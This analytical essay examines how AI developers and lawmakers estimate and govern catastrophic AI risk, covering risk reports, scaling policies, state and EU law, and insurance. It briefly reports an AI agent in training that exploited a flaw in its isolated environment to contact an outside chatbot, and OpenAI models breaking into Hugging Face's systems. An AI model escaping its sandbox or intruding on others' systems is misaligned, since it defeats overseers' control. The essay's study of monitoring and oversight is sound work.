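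Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August states its main claims in words. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that the company's precautions would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 75%, and another might take them to mean 5% and 55%. If every failure of the precautions led to a catastrophe, the risk would be

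1% × 25% = 0.25% for the first reader, and 5% × 45% = 2.25% for the second.

Because Anthropic describes risk in words, a regulator with a limit of 1% couldn't tell whether the models passed. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse, since a percentage would be an opinion that might look like a measurement. But it could publish a wide percentage range, which would make disagreements with reviewers much easier to find.

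The reports do contain information that a company would rather not publish. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that these chats ran without the filters for eleven months. Any risk estimate that assumed working filters was wrong for those chats. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing things it didn't have to.

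Outside reviewers work on terms that Anthropic agrees to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For METR's later review of automated research, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they affected the basis for its findings. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body inside Anthropic meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review. It also approves the choice of reviewers.

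### A pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy came closer to a fixed decision rule. Anthropic was to pause if a model needed safeguards that the company didn't yet have. In February 2026, it dropped this unilateral commitment in version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) described the new version as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

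The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the new policy, Anthropic can report that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead. If part of its justification is that its own model adds little to the risk, its board and the trust must approve the report.

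Suppose other developers' models create a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe and a new one would raise it to 2.1%. The increase looks small, but if ten developers each accept an increase that size, the yearly risk rises by a percentage point. Koessler and colleagues warned about using competitors' risk as a baseline in this way. The approval requirement makes someone accountable for the decision, but it doesn't limit the total risk.

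Anthropic has also kept revising its rules, issuing four further versions by 8 July. Between its two risk reports, it updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. Some revisions strengthened oversight, including the one that gave the trust its power over reviews. Companies in a young field have good reasons to revise their rules, but a threshold restrains a company much less if the company can change it between verdicts.

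On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company can evidently pause releases without a binding commitment. But outsiders had no published risk level they could have used to predict the pause, and they have none they can use to tell when it should end.

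### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards at three stages of a model's life: research, use by OpenAI employees, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training models to behave as intended is enough to prevent harm. Employees can then use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code.

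The same account describes how these safeguards worked on 20 September. An AI agent in training found a flaw in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order, so a faster decision would have reduced it more than a faster control. Timings like these are useful evidence for a risk estimate because an outsider can check them against the logs.

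Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs such safeguards even during development.

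This rule has had consequences for OpenAI's model Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for Astra's release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its safety rules at the time.

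OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian law, comes closest to a formal risk assessment. In it, OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that it will not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". But the document contains neither the estimates nor the acceptable levels, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

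OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This is a sensible way to handle weak evidence, because the developer bears the consequences of not knowing and is better placed than anyone else to run more tests. Anthropic might have reached a different verdict on automated research under the same practice, since METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

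OpenAI would like to go further and write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult. A safety case also needs a stated standard for what counts as safe enough, because without one nobody can judge whether the argument succeeds.

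In November, a few weeks after it dismissed three safety researchers, OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under a protocol that covers disputes, conversations with employees and publication. The arrangement could give outsiders a way to object before a decision, if a disagreement can delay a release.

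Google DeepMind uses a similar approach. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Once a model reaches one, a governance body within the company must judge the safety case adequate before the model's general release. As with the other two companies, the framework doesn't set a tolerable probability of catastrophe.

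### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

Developers who sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. They may give a range of percentages and losses in euros, or use words such as "unlikely" and "high". They must then define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain why they consider a given tier acceptable. They must also allow a safety margin and may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. The code requires almost every step from an estimate to a judgment, but developers choose how much risk to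 accept.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have more than $500m in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the AI news site TensorFeed. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability, so one developer might judge a 1-in-1,000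 yearly risk to be material while another dismisses it as negligible.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have given courts a standard to interpret, but no numerical threshold. Later amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents is shorter than California's.

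| Law | In force? | Who sets the acceptable risk? | Can the authorities stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | The developer, with reasons | The Commission can order a restriction or recall |
| SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | The developer | No, but the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The developer | No, but the state can fine a developer |

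These laws mainly improve the flow of information. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this reporting with recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such incidents. Gaps in reporting also make underwriters' later estimates less reliable.

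### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a US law that would take some of these decisions away from developers. They would have to assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

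Amodei objects to treating AI as having a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". This fits the view that a decision should depend on how much it changes the risk. But he doesn't say how small the risks would have to be to be acceptable, even though he has publicly put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. The agency would have to define "unacceptable" unless Congress did so first.

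In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) supports the power to block models but expects disputed judgment calls, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent them. He prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research, which an inspector could verify without estimating a risk. He estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

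David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often by supporting requirements that newcomers can't afford. In September he had told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather discipline developers through product liability than a system of approvals.

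The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable, because a $20m audit that is trivial for Anthropic could ruin a start-up. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as California does with its heaviest duties, but a small company with a dangerous model would then be exempt too. Capture is also a reason to have the risk assessed by someone with no stake in the answer, though it doesn't show that the risk is low.

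Liability has the advantage that nobody needs to estimate a probability in advance. A court looks at harm that has already happened, and the developer decides for itself how much to spend on caution. This can work well for losses the developer could pay. But even a company worth $1.5tn could cover less than a tenth of the damage from the invented $20tn epidemic, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent such an epidemic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and agrees with him. The European Union is also combining the two, with strict product liability rules that cover software from 9 December 2026.

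### What a refusal to insure reveals

Liability leads developers and their customers to seek insurance, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking regulators' permission for their own exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

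Insurance for smaller losses is still available. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a start-up, sells policies through Lloyd's that pay when a chatbot's errors lead to legal claims. AI developers need far more cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, which would pay for at most 0.3% of the losses from an attack that caused $100bn of damage.

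*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81bn at a valuation of $1.5tn. Its prospectus warned investors that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. This warning is about the size of the loss. It doesn't show how likely Anthropic considers a catastrophe, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

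An insurer's refusal is similarly ambiguous. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay $100m, and each has a 1% chance of a claim per year. The insurer holds enough capital for a 1-in-200 year, and capital costs it 5% a year. The price depends heavily on whether the claims come separately or all at once:

| | Claims are independent | All claims come together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $1bn | $1bn |
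| 1-in-200 loss | $1.9bn | $100bn |
| Lowest premium per policy | $1.1m | $6m |

Reading the $6m premium as a probability would suggest that each customer had a 6% chance of a claim, six times the actual chance. If customers would pay at most $3m, the insurer would stop selling the policy, although the chance of a claim was the same in both cases. AI risk could easily resemble the right-hand column, because thousands of businesses use the same few models. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company but not a single failure that caused 10,000 losses.

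An insurer that refuses cover doesn't expect to make money at a price people will pay. It may think a catastrophe is likely, but it may equally be concerned about losses that would hit many policyholders at once, unclear law or a lack of data. An offer of cover is no better as evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because the policy limit protects the insurer from most of the loss. Insurers would have to be asked directly how often they expect catastrophes, which the proposed "TRIP for AI" exercise could do.

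The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and a separate proposal for an "AI insurance stack" favour a public backstop, in which the government bears losses too large for private insurers. A backstop could keep ordinary AI cover on sale, as the terrorism programme did for terrorism cover. But if the backstop is free, developers have less reason to be careful. If the government charges for it in advance, it must estimate the probability of a loss to set the fee. A fair fee for the $20tn epidemic would be $0.2bn a year if it happens once in 100,000 years and $20bn if once in 1,000. The government could instead recover its costs afterwards, as the terrorism programme does, but no surcharge on the industry could recover $20tn.

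### Which steps are missing

Compared with the steps from commissioning estimates to applying a rule, current practice is strongest at the start and weakest in the middle:

| Step | What happens now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Developers write threat scenarios and test models extensively | Frequencies and losses from people with no stake in the release |
| Pooling | Outside reviewers comment on the developer's own estimate | Separate estimates, combined by a method fixed beforehand |
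| Summarising | Words such as "low", or a capability tier | The chance of exceeding a stated loss, with and without the release |
| Testing | METR and others examine the arguments, with growing access | A published range that a critic could show to be too narrow |
| Applying a stated rule | Crossing a capability threshold leads to stronger safeguards | A tolerable level of risk, and thresholds the developer can't change alone |

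Testing has improved the most in 2026. METR has publicly told Anthropic that one conclusion lacked support, and evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Pooling many people's risk estimates is almost absent. The surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute and by Saeri and colleagues do this, but they concern AI as a whole, and no developer has published a rule that requires it to consult them before a release.

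The missing steps could be taken with existing methods. Before its next verdict on biological risk, Anthropic could give its test results to three outside groups and ask each to estimate the yearly chance that someone uses the model in an attack that kills more than 50 people, the threshold in California's law. SaferAI's risk models already show how to break such a question into parts. The estimates might differ by a factor of 100, and Anthropic would then have to say whose estimate a verdict of "low" relied on.
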